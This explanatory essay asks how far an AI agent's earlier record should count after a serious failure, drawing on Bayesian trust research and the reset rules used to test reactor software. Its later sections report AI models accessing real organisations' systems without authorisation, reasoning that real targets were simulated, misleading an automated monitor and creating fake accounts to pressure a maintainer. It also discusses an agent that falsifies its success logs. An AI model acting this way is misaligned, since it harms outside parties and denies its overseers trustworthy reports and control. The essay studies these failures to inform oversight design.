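Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, asked 500 people to guess which of two decks a card had come from. The researchers varied the proportions of spades and diamonds in the decks to change how strongly the card pointed to one deck. People overreacted to weak evidence, treating the weakest as if it were twice as strong as it was, and underreacted to strong evidence. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The same pattern appeared in basketball fans' predictions of game results and in betting and financial markets.

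In the billing example, a success has a likelihood ratio of 1.01 and a failure has one of 100 in the other direction. If people treat them as they treated the cards, they will overreact to each success and underreact to the failure. A formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted in an earlier version of the paper implies that people would divide the odds by about 17 after the failure, and that about 106 successes would restore them.

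This is an extrapolation, because the likelihood ratios in the card experiment ranged only from about 1.02 to 20. People in the experiment also paid too little attention to the number of signals, so a manager might give 1,000 successes too little weight. Drawing a spade also does no harm comparable to losing customer records. Still, the finding undermines the assumption that a steep fall in trust must be an overreaction.

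Research on automated systems suggests that only a minority of people may weight failures much more heavily than successes. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) reports the threat-detector study that sorted people into three groups. Its 130 participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Chung and Yang modelled each person's trust as the share of successes in a running tally, in which successes and failures could have different weights. Someone using Bayes' rule to estimate the detector's reliability would weight them equally.

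The largest group, 91 people whom Chung and Yang call "Bayesian decision makers", came close to this, giving a success an average weight of 2.21 and a failure 1.88. The 25 "disbelievers" gave a failure about 15 times the weight of a success. The other 14 people's ratings swung too much for the model to describe well.

Even when successes and failures have equal weight, a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it if the tally contains more successes than failures. Ordinary counting can therefore produce an asymmetry that looks like negativity bias. But Guo and Yang fitted a similar model to 39 people working with simulated drones and found that failures generally had the larger weight (*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, 2020). Failures were common in both experiments. The detector in Chung and Yang's study was wrong at least 30% of the time, so its users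 had little reason to be surprised by an error.

### Reactions that Bayes' rule does not support

Luck affects trust more than it should. Participants in Yang and colleagues' memory task lost more trust over the same mistake when it left them with the wrong answer. Under Bayes' rule, a destructive change that a reviewer catches should count against the billing agent as much as one that goes through. The amount of damage matters separately because it affects how much the company would lose if the agent failed again.

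Some reactions to the timing of failures are also hard to justify. If the agent stays the same and its tasks are independent, two failures divide the odds by 10,000 whether they happen on the same day or a year apart. Some of the language models in Chen's experiment still directed more of their checks at a partner whose failures had come close together.

Clusters of failures can be informative when those assumptions don't hold. Two failures in a row after a long clean record might mean that an update has made the agent worse, which would justify more suspicion. Or one bug might have caused both, and they should then count as little more than one failure. The company would have to investigate to tell which.

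Another problem is trust that stays low after a system has become reliable. Each success should restore a little confidence even if the agent hasn't changed, and confidence should return faster if the overseer knows that the developer has fixed it. Yet participants in Rittenberg and colleagues' study, who got no feedback on an aid's answers, lost trust in it as it improved.

People can also keep a mistaken bad impression without making any error in their reasoning. Denrell analyses the "hot stove effect", in which people collect less evidence about things that have gone badly and so fail to correct bad first impressions. In one example, the true average payoff of an option is zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average result is positive, but only once more if it is negative. About 59% of learners end up with a negative average.

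Accounting for sample size does not fully solve this. Denrell shows that, under standard assumptions, most Bayesian learners still underestimate an option if they sample it less after poor results. Their estimates are right on average because a smaller number of learners overestimate it by more.

*Why So Cynical?* describes a similar problem in people's trust in one another. People learn whether a stranger will honour their trust only if they give it, so those who wrongly refuse never discover their mistake. In an experiment, people watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust them in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy.

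A company that switches its agent off after a failure creates the same problem, because it stops collecting the evidence that could show the decision was wrong. If the agent instead keeps proposing changes and a person reviews each one, the company keeps learning about the agent, and may learn faster than before if the reviewer pays attention.

### What to copy from people and what to correct

A rule for revoking autonomy should respond to a failure as sharply as people do, and more sharply if the agent is highly reliable. Suppose the company keeps a score, adding one point for each success and subtracting three for each failure, as in the memory experiment. An unsound billing agent would gain 96 points in a typical 100 changes, so its score would keep rising while it destroyed records. With a penalty of 463 points, the score would fall over time for any agent that failed more than about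 once in 464 changes.

Under the rule, the company should also forgive a failure more readily when it had good reasons for its earlier trust, as people tend to. Those reasons have to come from relevant evidence, so the company should give less credit for successes on different kinds of task or from before a major update, and none for changes whose results nobody would have noticed.

Luck and shock should not affect the score. The company can limit their influence by deciding in advance how much each kind of failure counts, and by including the failures that reviewers catch. Some errors may deserve only a small penalty or none. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which people trusted a nuclear plant's managers more after the managers shut the plant down and warned residents, even though the only problem was a faulty warning system. A billing agent that stops unnecessarily to ask about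 a deletion makes a similar mistake, which a careful agent may be more likely to make than a reckless one.

The penalty of 463 depends on the failure rates the company assumed. If unsound agents failed once in 1,000 changes instead of once in 100, a failure would divide the odds by only 10, but the agent would need about 2,560 successes to make up for it. The company should therefore try several plausible failure rates before setting a penalty.

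## Should one serious failure erase the whole record?

The alternative to a penalty score is a reset, in which engineers fix the system and it must pass the original test again from the start. Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that a reset can be less cautious than counting the whole record, even though it gives the system no credit for anything it did before it failed.

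### Testing a reactor's protection software

The problem came up during the assessment of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The design allowed the software to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a set of sensor readings that calls for a shutdown. The requirement was modest because the reactor had other protections, including a simple backup system that used no software. The licensing decision rested on qualitative arguments, but the utility company offered to support the figure with a statistical test. It owned a simulator that could generate realistic demands.

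The test had to give 99% confidence that the software's probability of failure was below 1 in 1,000. The number of demands needed depends on what the assessor believes beforehand. Littlewood and Wright used a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They also assumed that demands are independent, which is plausible for a reactor because real demands occur far apart. After *n* demands without a failure, the probability that the software is still worse than 1 in 1,000 is 0.999^(*n*+1). This drops below 1% when *n* reaches 4,602.

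If the software failed during the test, engineers would have to find and remove the fault, since the regulator would not accept software with a known fault. Some people involved proposed treating the repaired software as completely new, so that it would have to handle another 4,602 demands without failing.

However, bad software can eventually pass by luck. Software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has about a 1% chance of getting through 4,602 demands without failing, so it would pass after about a hundred attempts on average, even with no fixes. A hundred attempts is a lot when testing on a reactor simulator, but perhaps not when running automated tests on an AI agent.

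### Early and late failures

Littlewood and Wright proposed counting every demand, including those before the failure. With one failure on the record, the software needs 6,635 demands in total to reach 99% confidence. This total is the same whenever the failure happened, so the number of failure-free demands still needed is 6,635 minus the number already run.

If the software fails on demand 1,000, it needs another 5,635 clean demands, about 1,000 more than after a reset. The worst case is a failure on the first demand, which leaves 6,634 to go. If the software fails on demand 4,602, when it was about to pass, it needs only 2,033 more. The break-even point is a failure on demand 2,033, after which the software needs 4,602 clean demands, the same as after a reset.

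A reset is therefore too lenient after an early failure, when the assessor has seen few successes to weigh against it. It is too harsh after a late failure, because one failure does not cancel all of the thousands of successes before it.

The same method works for repeated failures. The required total rises to 8,402 demands with two failures and 10,041 with three. If the software fails on demand 1,200, it then needs 5,435 more demands without a failure (the paper prints 5,335, a subtraction error). If it fails again 2,500 demands later, it has run 3,700 and needs another 4,702. Software that isn't good enough may never pass, because each failure raises the total again.

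The billing agent failed on its 1,001st change. To be 99% confident that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 changes, the company would need to see another 5,634 changes without a failure. Reviewing them at $5 each would cost $28,170.

With a uniform prior, the chance that the next change fails is about 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 6,800 in the two-type calculation. The chance is higher because the uniform prior gives very little weight to failure rates as low as 1 in 10,000. A company with good evidence about how its agent was built and tested should use that evidence. Littlewood and Wright chose the uniform prior only to illustrate the case where an assessor has none.

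### A different safety goal

Littlewood and Wright were dissatisfied with their own rule. Being 99% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, and the rule puts no limit on how much higher. The people who depend on a reactor want to know how likely the software is to work when they need it.

Littlewood and Wright therefore considered a second goal, a high enough chance that the software survives a given number of future demands. After *N* clean demands, the chance of surviving the next *m* is (*N*+1)/(*N*+1+*m*). To compare the two goals fairly, they chose a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, which also takes 4,602 clean demands to meet.

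With one failure on the record, the chance of survival is roughly the square of what it would be without it. To get back to 99%, the software needs about twice as many demands in total, or 9,229. Even if it fails on demand 4,602, the last possible moment, it needs 4,627 more, so every failure requires more additional demands than restarting the count from zero would.

| Failure on demand | Further clean demands for 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Further clean demands for a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 | Further clean demands after a reset |
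|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 | 4,602 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 | 4,602 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 | 4,602 |

The goals give different answers because a failure changes the average of the assessor's beliefs more than it changes their upper limit. After 4,602 demands without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is about 1 in 4,600. For software that passes the confidence test with one failure in 6,635 demands, that chance is about 1 in 3,300. Both meet the requirement of 99% confidence, but the software with the failure is about 40% more likely to fail on the next demand. The survival goal allows for this difference, and after 9,229 demands the chance is back to about 1 in 4,600.

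Littlewood and Wright prefer the survival goal for safety-critical systems. It also seems closer to what the billing company cares about, since the company pays for actual failures. The gap between the goals widens if the company considers more future demands. A goal of surviving 1,000 demands can be set so that it also requires 4,602 clean demands at first. A failure at the last moment then requires 5,079 more.

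### When nobody can justify a prior

These results depend on the uniform prior, which few assessors would defend because it implies an even chance that the software fails more than half the time. Researchers at City, University of London, where Littlewood and Wright worked, have since developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The method then gives the least favourable conclusion supported by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

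In that example, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10,000, because nothing the assessor said implies that the software is any better. It puts the other 10% at a failure probability high enough to be dangerous but low enough that the software has a fair chance of passing the test. The assessor need not believe any of this, but has no evidence against it.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, applied this method to Littlewood and Wright's survival goal. They kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. To show a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, the software then needed 46,861 clean demands, about ten times as many as before. With one failure, the total was 52,320.

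Software that fails at the last moment would therefore need only 5,459 more clean demands, about 12% of what a reset would require. When Salako and Muhammad moved the upper boundary from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 100,000, software that failed at the last moment needed a little over half as many clean demands as a reset would require. Littlewood and Wright's result that every failure requires more clean demands than a reset depends on their prior as well as their goal. An early failure still requires more than a reset in all of these cases.

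The same method can also imply that a system should never recover. If the upper boundary is above about 1 in 4,600, no number of clean demands after a failure is enough to meet the goal. The failure shows that the software is not perfect, so in the worst case the assessor has no grounds for believing that it is any better than the boundary, however often it succeeds. Salako and Muhammad argue that this is not too cautious, because it correctly reflects how little the assessor knew to begin with.

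### What a repair changes

All these calculations treat the software as equally reliable before and after the repair. Littlewood and Wright give the engineers no credit for removing a fault, because nobody knows how much that fault contributed to the failure rate. They cite evidence that the contributions of individual faults can vary by several orders of magnitude and may be tiny.

Littlewood and Wright's calculation also covers a repair that achieves nothing, but they concede that it does not allow for one that introduces a new fault, which could make the software worse by any amount. That possibility was the original reason for proposing a reset. If the repaired software might be worse than the old version, the old successes may be weak evidence of how well it will perform.

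The international safety standard IEC 61508 is similarly strict. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, it accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system used under identical conditions, so any change in effect resets the record. Salako and colleagues think it is reasonable to object that this is too strict. Small changes can make a system much less reliable, but they rarely do. The old record is therefore still relevant, although it is hard to decide how much to discount it.

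The discount should depend on the kind of repair. Suppose the billing company leaves its agent unchanged and adds a separate check that blocks suspicious deletions. Salako and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The new system can fail dangerously only where the old one would have failed too, so it should be at least as safe. They still allow for some doubt, since added safety features have occasionally made systems worse.

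If the company retrains the underlying model instead, it has much less reason to rely on the old record. Retraining adjusts parameters that affect the model's behaviour on many tasks, so trying to make the agent more careful with deletions could also change how it corrects addresses. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a study of software for self-driving cars, Salako and Muhammad (2026) treat further training as a significant update. They say their results apply only between such updates, unless someone extends the method to account for the change.

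### What a new version can inherit

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much an old version's record can support claims about a new version's reliability. This depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old.

In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the old version fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. Before any tests of the new version, the worst-case estimate of its failure probability is 11%, because the worst case assumes that the new version fails every time if either belief is wrong. Passing a short test makes that implausible. After 10 demands without a failure, the estimate falls to 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is 0.104%. With a uniform prior and no inherited record, 10 demands without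 a failure would leave an estimate of about 8%.

However many tests the new version passes, though, the estimate never drops below 0.1%, because the new version could be exactly as bad as the old one, and the old one's failure rate could be only just under 1 in 1,000. To lower the estimate further, the assessor needs stronger beliefs about the old version. Believing that it might have no faults would be enough, but a version that has just failed because of a fault cannot be fault-free.

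The limit would be a problem for the billing company. With a uniform prior, 1,000 successes and one failure give 99% confidence only that the old agent fails less than about once in 150 changes. Under the simplest version of Littlewood and colleagues' method, the estimate for the repaired agent could never be better than that. If the company ignored the old record and started again from a uniform prior, it would reach the same estimate after about 150 clean changes. The old record would help for the first few changes but soon become irrelevant.

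More detailed beliefs about the old version remove much of this difficulty, but the assessor must still decide how far to trust the repair. In another example, the old version fails about once in 1,000 demands on average, and the assessor can specify a full range of beliefs about it. If they are 90% confident that the new version is no worse, 100,000 demands without a failure lower the worst-case estimate of its failure rate to 0.0114%. A standard test from scratch would need only 40,394 failure-free demands to give 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, 100,000 failure-free demands support an estimate of 0.00263%, and the standard test would need about 175,000 to support the same figure.

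The comparison is rough, because one method estimates the average failure probability and the other sets an upper limit. Still, it suggests that an old record saves much testing only when the company is almost certain that its repair did no harm. Littlewood and colleagues suggest much less confidence for ordinary bug fixes. They give 50% as a cautious figure, reasoning that programmers are more likely to improve software than to make it worse.

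They also warn against using beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one, even when an assessor is sure that the new version is no worse. This shortcut is optimistic, although it sounds cautious, because a repair may have removed only the worst behaviour and left a mediocre system, which is harder to expose in testing than a terrible one. In the example above, the shortcut's estimate after 100,000 clean demands is only about a third of the worst-case figure.

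A longer record does not always help either. Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has driven without a fatal accident in one city and is about to move to another with similar or easier conditions. As the record from the first city grows, the car at first needs fewer test miles in the second, and sometimes none. Beyond a certain point, the number of miles needed rises again without limit. This happens because the stated beliefs do not rule out that the car is dangerous in the second city exactly when it is excellent in the first. A longer first record makes it more likely that the car is excellent there, so this possibility matters more.

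This is an odd conclusion, and few companies would want to act on it directly, but it reveals a gap in the argument for keeping a record. Even strong evidence about the old version cannot show that the change was safe, so the company needs separate evidence about the change.

### Similar tests and missing details

A long run without failures is weaker evidence of reliability if the tests resemble one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied assessors who suspect that their test outcomes are not independent. In one example, an assessor starts 75% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. As the system passes more tests, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls.

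Confidence falls because an unreliable system could also produce a very long clean run if its successes tend to come together. The tests might all have been easy, or the method for detecting failures might be faulty. A few failures can help because they rule out the possibility that all the outcomes are tied together. Confidence can then approach 100%, although this may take an enormous number of clean tests. Each additional failure adds substantially to that number, which Salako and Zhao note is consistent with Littlewood and Wright's findings. Consecutive failures add even more.

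This affects resets as well as inherited records, because a repaired agent could pass the new test on easy or repetitive tasks.

Missing details about the failure can matter even more. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a hazard. Before testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails less than about once in 9 billion decisions. A long run without failures raises the assessor's confidence in a somewhat weaker claim to 95%. The monitor then fails once, and Salako and Muhammad consider how many failure-free decisions it takes to get back to 95%.

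Suppose the monitor had made about 900 billion clean decisions before it failed, so that a reset would require another 900 billion. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the monitor needs roughly 10 billion more clean decisions, about 1% of a reset. If the log also records which of the two kinds of failure it was, and the assessor can set a tiny minimum probability for each kind, the monitor needs about 10 trillion, or 11 times a reset. If the assessor can set a minimum only for their combined probability, no number of clean decisions is enough.

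Knowing the kind of failure makes such a difference because a good monitor might practically never fail in one of the two ways. If good monitors almost never miss a hazard, a single miss is overwhelming evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred cannot draw this conclusion. These are worst-case results for an illustrative system, and the numbers are far beyond anything a billing agent would encounter. But the billing company should still record what kind of failure it had. If a sound agent would sometimes mistype an address but almost never delete customer records, counting both simply as failures makes the deletion look much less serious than it is.

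### The case for and against a full reset

The case for a reset is strongest when a major change, such as retraining, follows the failure. The result is a new agent that may behave differently in ways nobody has checked, and the earlier successes belong to its predecessor. Keeping those successes on the record requires a judgement about how likely the change was to do harm, and a small difference in that judgement can greatly change the conclusion. The developers who made the repair are often best placed to judge this, but they may want the agent's autonomy restored as soon as possible. A reset avoids the need for this judgement because the agent only has to pass the test.

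The best argument against a reset is that it erases the failure along with the successes. An agent that failed on its first change would face the same test as one that had never failed, and a developer could keep submitting new versions until one passed by luck. Littlewood and Wright argue that some of the doubt raised by a system's failure should carry over even if engineers scrap the system and build another. The failure may show that the development team is not very competent or that the task is harder than it looked, and either would make the next system more likely to fail.

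A reset is also wasteful if the agent has barely changed and failed only after a long run of successes. Those successes are still good evidence if they came from relevant tasks and the agent was not hiding other failures.

These arguments are compatible, because the company can treat successes and failures differently. After a major change, it could discard the successes and keep the failure, as if the agent had failed on its first change. If it only added a check on deletions, it could keep both. The table shows how many further clean changes the billing agent would need under each approach to give 99% confidence that its failure rate is below the target, assuming a uniform prior.

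| What stays on the record | Target of 1 in 1,000 | Target of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The successes and the failure | 5,634 | 0 |
| Only the failure | 6,634 | 660 |
| Nothing (full reset) | 4,602 | 458 |

A full reset is the easiest option for the agent under the stricter target, because its 1,000 successes offset only about half of the failure's effect. Under the looser target, the agent still passes if the company counts its whole record, so a reset would mean reviewing 458 changes to establish what the record already shows.

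## Does it matter whether the failure was an error, a choice or a concealment?

The billing agent that destroyed the customer records might have misread a field, or it might have had clear warning of the risk and gone ahead anyway. It might also have reported afterwards that the change had succeeded. A false report would probably worry the manager most, and it would make the agent's earlier successes weaker evidence of its reliability.

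### Competence and integrity

Researchers call a failure a competence violation if a system performed worse than people expected, and an integrity violation if it broke a principle they expected it to respect, for example by lying or breaking a promise. *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023) summarises the usual explanation for why people react differently to the two, which goes back to Reeder and Brewer (1979) and was applied to broken trust by Kim and colleagues (2004). According to this explanation, people think that even very capable individuals sometimes make mistakes, so they don't conclude much from one poor performance. They also think that honest people behave honestly in every situation, and that dishonest people do so when it suits them. So they conclude from a single dishonest act that a person is dishonest, but learn very little about someone's character from a single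 honest one.

If those beliefs are right, Bayes' rule supports the conclusion. Suppose an honest agent would hide one failure in 1,000 and a dishonest agent would hide half of them. A hidden failure divides the odds that the agent is honest by 500, while a failure the agent reports only doubles them.

### Experiments on errors and choices

A choice can be harmful without being dishonest. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared an error with a choice that the partner openly admitted. On two simulated military missions, 44 students followed a partner that could supposedly detect explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the rest. On each mission an explosive went off a few metres ahead, harming nobody. On one mission the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the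 explosive, and on the other that it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time.

The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence (concern for their interests) and integrity (adherence to principles they found acceptable) from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
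| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

All three ratings rose after the partner blamed its sensor, although the ability rating stayed well below its starting level. After the partner said it had chosen the risky route, only the ability rating recovered, and the benevolence rating fell further. The pattern was the same for human and robot partners.

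Every student heard an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come with time. Time would not explain why benevolence rose in one case and fell in the other. The error explanation also included an admission of fault, which may have worked as an apology.

The students' forgiveness is a poor guide to which failure is more likely to happen again. A sensor too weak to detect one explosive will probably miss the next one like it, but a partner that put speed first might put safety first if told to.

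*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025) tested a more selfish choice. Nagy's thesis, which describes the experiment in detail, analyses data from 217 of the 268 people recruited. Participants played seven rounds of an online game with a robot called Pepper. In each round, both players collected coins in a maze, then each decided, without seeing the other's decision, whether to add their coins to a team score or keep them. The team scored only if both contributed. Pepper contributed its coins in the first three rounds. From the fourth round on, it either found no coins or found some and kept them. The team scored nothing either way, so only the reason for the failure differed.

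After each failure, Pepper apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself, offered to make up for the loss or stayed silent. On a scale from 1 to 7, average moral trust in these groups ranged from 3.8 to 4.7 when Pepper had found no coins and from 1.9 to 3.1 when it had kept them. Trust in its performance did not differ significantly. In the silent groups, 22% of people who played with the incompetent robot kept their own coins in the last round, compared with 61% of those who played with the selfish one. Across all the groups, people contributed to the team significantly less often with the selfish robot. An offer to make up for the loss left people more willing to work with Pepper again than an apology did (3.95 compared with 2.60).

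Other results are mixed. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), a laboratory study at the same university, found that integrity violations damaged moral trust more, while competence violations damaged trust in performance more. A robot that denied its failure made people more uncomfortable than one that apologised or offered compensation. But in a trust game with human or machine partners, Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2022) found a distinct effect only for failures of ability. Violations of integrity and benevolence did not differ in their effects on people's ratings.

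Participants could see both Pepper and the military partner fail, so these experiments can't show how people reassess earlier successes when they discover a hidden failure.

### What a hidden failure does to the earlier record

Suppose the billing agent writes its own log and marks the destructive change as successful. The company learns about the lost records from a customer.

If the agent had reported the failure honestly, the odds that it is sound would still be about 210 to 1. After a hidden failure, the company also has to ask how much evidence the 1,000 recorded successes provide. If an agent marks every change as successful whether or not the agent is sound, each entry has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and a thousand of them don't change the initial odds.

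An agent might also hide only a share *h* of its failures. The probability of a clean entry is then 1 − 0.0001(1 − *h*) for a sound agent and 1 − 0.01(1 − *h*) for an unsound one. The table shows how quickly the record loses its value as *h* rises, assuming that hidden failures are almost never discovered in other ways.

| Share of failures the agent hides | Likelihood ratio of one clean entry | Odds of a sound agent after 1,000 clean entries | Odds after the destroyed records |
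|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 21,000 to 1 | 210 to 1 |
| Half | 1.005 | 143 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.001 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.03 to 1 |
| All | 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 |

The company cannot tell from one hidden failure which row applies. If it had considered every share equally likely, for sound and unsound agents alike, the 1,000 entries would multiply the odds that the agent is sound by only about 5. The agent would have about a 5% chance of being sound, compared with 99.5% after an honest error. In effect, the company would count the failure but disregard nearly all of the successes, which is harsher than a full reset.

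An independent log can make the old entries usable as evidence again. Suppose the database keeps its own history of every change, which the agent cannot edit. If the company checks all 1,000 entries against this history and finds that every change was good, each entry regains its likelihood ratio of 1.01 and the odds return to 210 to 1. If the company assumes the agent hides every failure and checks only 463 entries, all of them good, the odds are even, because the unchecked entries still provide no evidence.

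Customers can provide similar evidence. If they would notice and report nine failures in ten, 1,000 changes without a complaint raise the odds to about 7,700 to 1, whatever the agent wrote in its log. Such evidence is useful if it reflects the actual changes and someone would recognise a failure in it.

Checking the old entries restores the evidence that the agent is competent, but it does not make the agent's reports reliable, so the company will also need independent evidence of the agent's future successes.

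### Anthropic's changing diagnosis

Investigators may not know for weeks what kind of failure occurred. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were taking tests that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have believed their targets were part of the simulation.

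Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and revised the explanation of what went wrong. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. It also identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence of what they had done.

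The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. To test this, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs that the original had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the original had clearly treated only about 1% as real.

The researchers also reran the model from two points in the incident after adding stronger evidence that the systems were real. At the second point, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but its actions barely changed. It gave up its original approach only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live system on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

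A simple mistake about the surroundings does not explain this well, since better evidence should have corrected such a mistake. The evidence does not establish deliberate dishonesty either. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers told it that its operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. An analysis of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was less certain than it claimed, but Anthropic considers that analysis inconclusive.

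The same assessment points to different causes in the other incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Further evidence that the company was real made little difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which it engaged with the company's system from 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.
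- An unreleased research model lost its original target, examined the internet at length and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When the researchers reran it with an explicit way to give up, it did so every time within four turns of losing the target.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a fault in the testing software prevented it. It tried seven more times before the session ended.

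If the incident form had allowed only one cause, investigators would have listed the configuration error for all four. That would have been true but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why some models continued when they had reason to stop. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in training, but it concluded that it had been wrong to leave certain alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training and that this probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

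Anthropic was assessing its own models, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic could reassess the models' records because it had transcripts of their actions as well as their explanations. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. After finding that incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

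Such a search still depends on the reviewer. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. The monitor had accepted the claim in the reasoning that everything was simulated. For failures of this kind, a clean result from that monitor would have been almost no evidence that the model had behaved well, even though the model had not hidden its actions.

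The finding of no concealment applies only to these four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting harmful code. The model was deceiving an outsider rather than hiding a failure from the people running the test, but this still makes it harder to assume that its own reports would be honest.

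### Do these categories fit AI systems?

Error, choice and concealment are categories for people, and it is reasonable to doubt that they apply to software. Kox and colleagues acknowledge that intent is debatable in machines, whose priorities come from their developers. Lee and See preferred to discuss automation in terms of its performance, process and purpose. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022) describes a taxonomy that apparently comes from *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues, 2020). It sorts the causes of failure into design, system, user and expectation, none of which requires a view about what a machine intended.

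Investigators can also distinguish error from choice without establishing intent, by asking what would have prevented the failure. A failure is an error if correct information would have stopped the system, and a choice if the system had that information and acted anyway. Investigators can test this by rerunning the system with different information. By this standard, Opus 4.7 made an error about its authorisation. Mythos 5 came closer to making a choice, at least until the evidence was unambiguous. The test is imperfect because the edited transcripts cannot fully reproduce the original conditions and may already contain harmful actions that the model simply continues.

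An agent can conceal a failure without intending to. If it reports success without checking, it leaves the same clean entry as an agent that lies, and the two entries are equally weak evidence. Intent still matters when deciding what to do next, because an extra check would probably fix the careless agent, but an agent that produces false reports to avoid being stopped might get around the check as well.

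The objection is stronger against the idea that one dishonest act reveals a lasting character. AI models can behave very differently in slightly different conditions. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Behavior also differs between versions. In a simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Evidence from an incident is therefore strongest for the same version in similar conditions.

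Despite this variability, a failure still matters even if the model claimed to be in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

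### Facts a rule can use before the cause is known

The billing company cannot wait six weeks for a diagnosis before deciding whether to review its agent's next change. Its first decision has to rest on facts it can establish quickly from logs and permissions:

- what the agent did, and whether its permissions covered it
- whether the agent had received an instruction or warning against the action
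- whether the agent reported the failure, and whether its report matches the database's own history
- how many of its earlier successes the company can verify without relying on the agent's account

The agent's explanation can help investigators decide where to look, but it should not earn the agent any leniency at this stage. The students in Kox and colleagues' experiment regained trust after a short explanation they could not check, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor built to catch reckless actions.

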